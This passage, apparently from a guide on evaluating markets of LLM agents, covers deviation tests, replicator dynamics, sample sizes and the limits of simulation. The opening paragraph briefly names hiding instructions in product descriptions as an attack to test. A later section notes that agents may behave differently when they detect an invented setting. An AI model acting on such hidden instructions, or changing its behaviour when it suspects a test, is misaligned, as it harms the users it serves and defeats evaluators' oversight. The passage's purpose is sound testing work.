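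Besides false limits, the tester can try other deviations by a principal, such as switching models, opening extra accounts, replying before checking its facts or hiding instructions in a product description. The largest gain the tester finds is a lower bound on what a principal could gain by deviating, because an untried strategy might earn more. A demanding version of this test trains an agent for profit against the system, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues did with their seller.

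Mixing models shows whether a result depends on everyone using the same one. Tewolde and colleagues ran every possible match-up of their six models, then simulated how the mix would change if users moved toward models that earn more. In a standard version of this calculation, called replicator dynamics,

new share = old share × (the model's average gain / the average gain of all users).

Suppose many companies in the supplier example meet in random pairs, and 10% of them use model A. The companies using A average $72.50, the others average $51.75, and the overall average is $53.83. In the next round, A's share rises to about 13%, and it keeps rising until every company uses A.

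This example also shows how a pilot can mislead. The average company gains $52.50 when no one uses A and more when 10% use it, so a small trial would look like a success for the whole market. When everyone uses A, the average falls to $50. Tests should therefore include the mix of models users are likely to end up with, as well as the mix at launch.

The tester should then vary the number of agents, what they know, and how many search results they receive. In the auction of Erdogan and colleagues, revealing exact values lowered welfare for nine of ten models, so results under one disclosure policy may not hold under another. An accidental leak, in which only one side learns the other's limits, is also worth testing. The number of search results matters because longer lists hurt some models' customers in Magentic Marketplace.

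If the system does badly, the tester has to find out whether to change the model or the rules. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, varied the two separately in simulated groups. Better rules helped when they fixed how the group gathered and used shared information. They lost their advantage when a stronger model could do the same work directly, or when the signals they relied on were uninformative or impossible to check. A platform can test all four combinations of old and new model with old and new rules. If the new model does as well under the old rules as under the new ones, the platform can keep the old rules. It should also test a deliberately broken version of the new rules. For example, if it shuffles reputation scores among sellers and the benefit remains, the scores did not cause the benefit.

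Every test needs to be repeated, both with the same price limits and with new ones. Repeating one case measures only how much the models' behaviour varies, so new cases are needed to show whether the result holds across the market. Albayaydh and Zhao used 30 trials per condition, which can reveal only large effects. If none of 30 trials fails, the true failure rate could still be about 10%. The efficiency of their smaller model varied by about 15 percentage points around its average, so comparing two conditions with 30 trials each could reliably detect only differences well above 8 points. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take more than 400 trials per condition.

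The tester should also read some transcripts, especially of failures, since software can misclassify a deal that the agents worded in an unexpected way. Albayaydh and Zhao cite an attempt to reproduce LLM-Deliberation that found results can depend on the model and on how researchers set up the framework. A platform should therefore repeat the tests with its own prompts and software instead of relying on published scores.

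### What simulation can't show

In a simulation, the tester decides what each outcome is worth. Real principals may not know their own limits, may describe them badly, or may care about things the tester left out, such as keeping a supplier in business. A high welfare score in the simulation therefore doesn't show that the agents would serve such people well.

Simulated participants also rarely leave. On a real platform, a seller that keeps losing money would quit, and new sellers would arrive with strategies that exploit the platform's rules. The owners of real agents rewrite prompts after a bad month, and may hold back from exploiting the rules because of contracts, the law or their reputation. A tester can simulate some of this behavior, but only by assuming how people behave. Agents may behave differently if they can tell that the shops and customers are invented.

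A platform can learn more from a small live trial with low stakes and a cap on losses. It should compare whole markets, for example by using the new rules in some cities and the old rules in others. If it applied different rules to users in the same market, those users would still compete with one another, and one group's gain might be the other's loss. Even a live trial covers only the models and strategies present at the time, so the platform would need to keep measuring each side's gains after the full launch.
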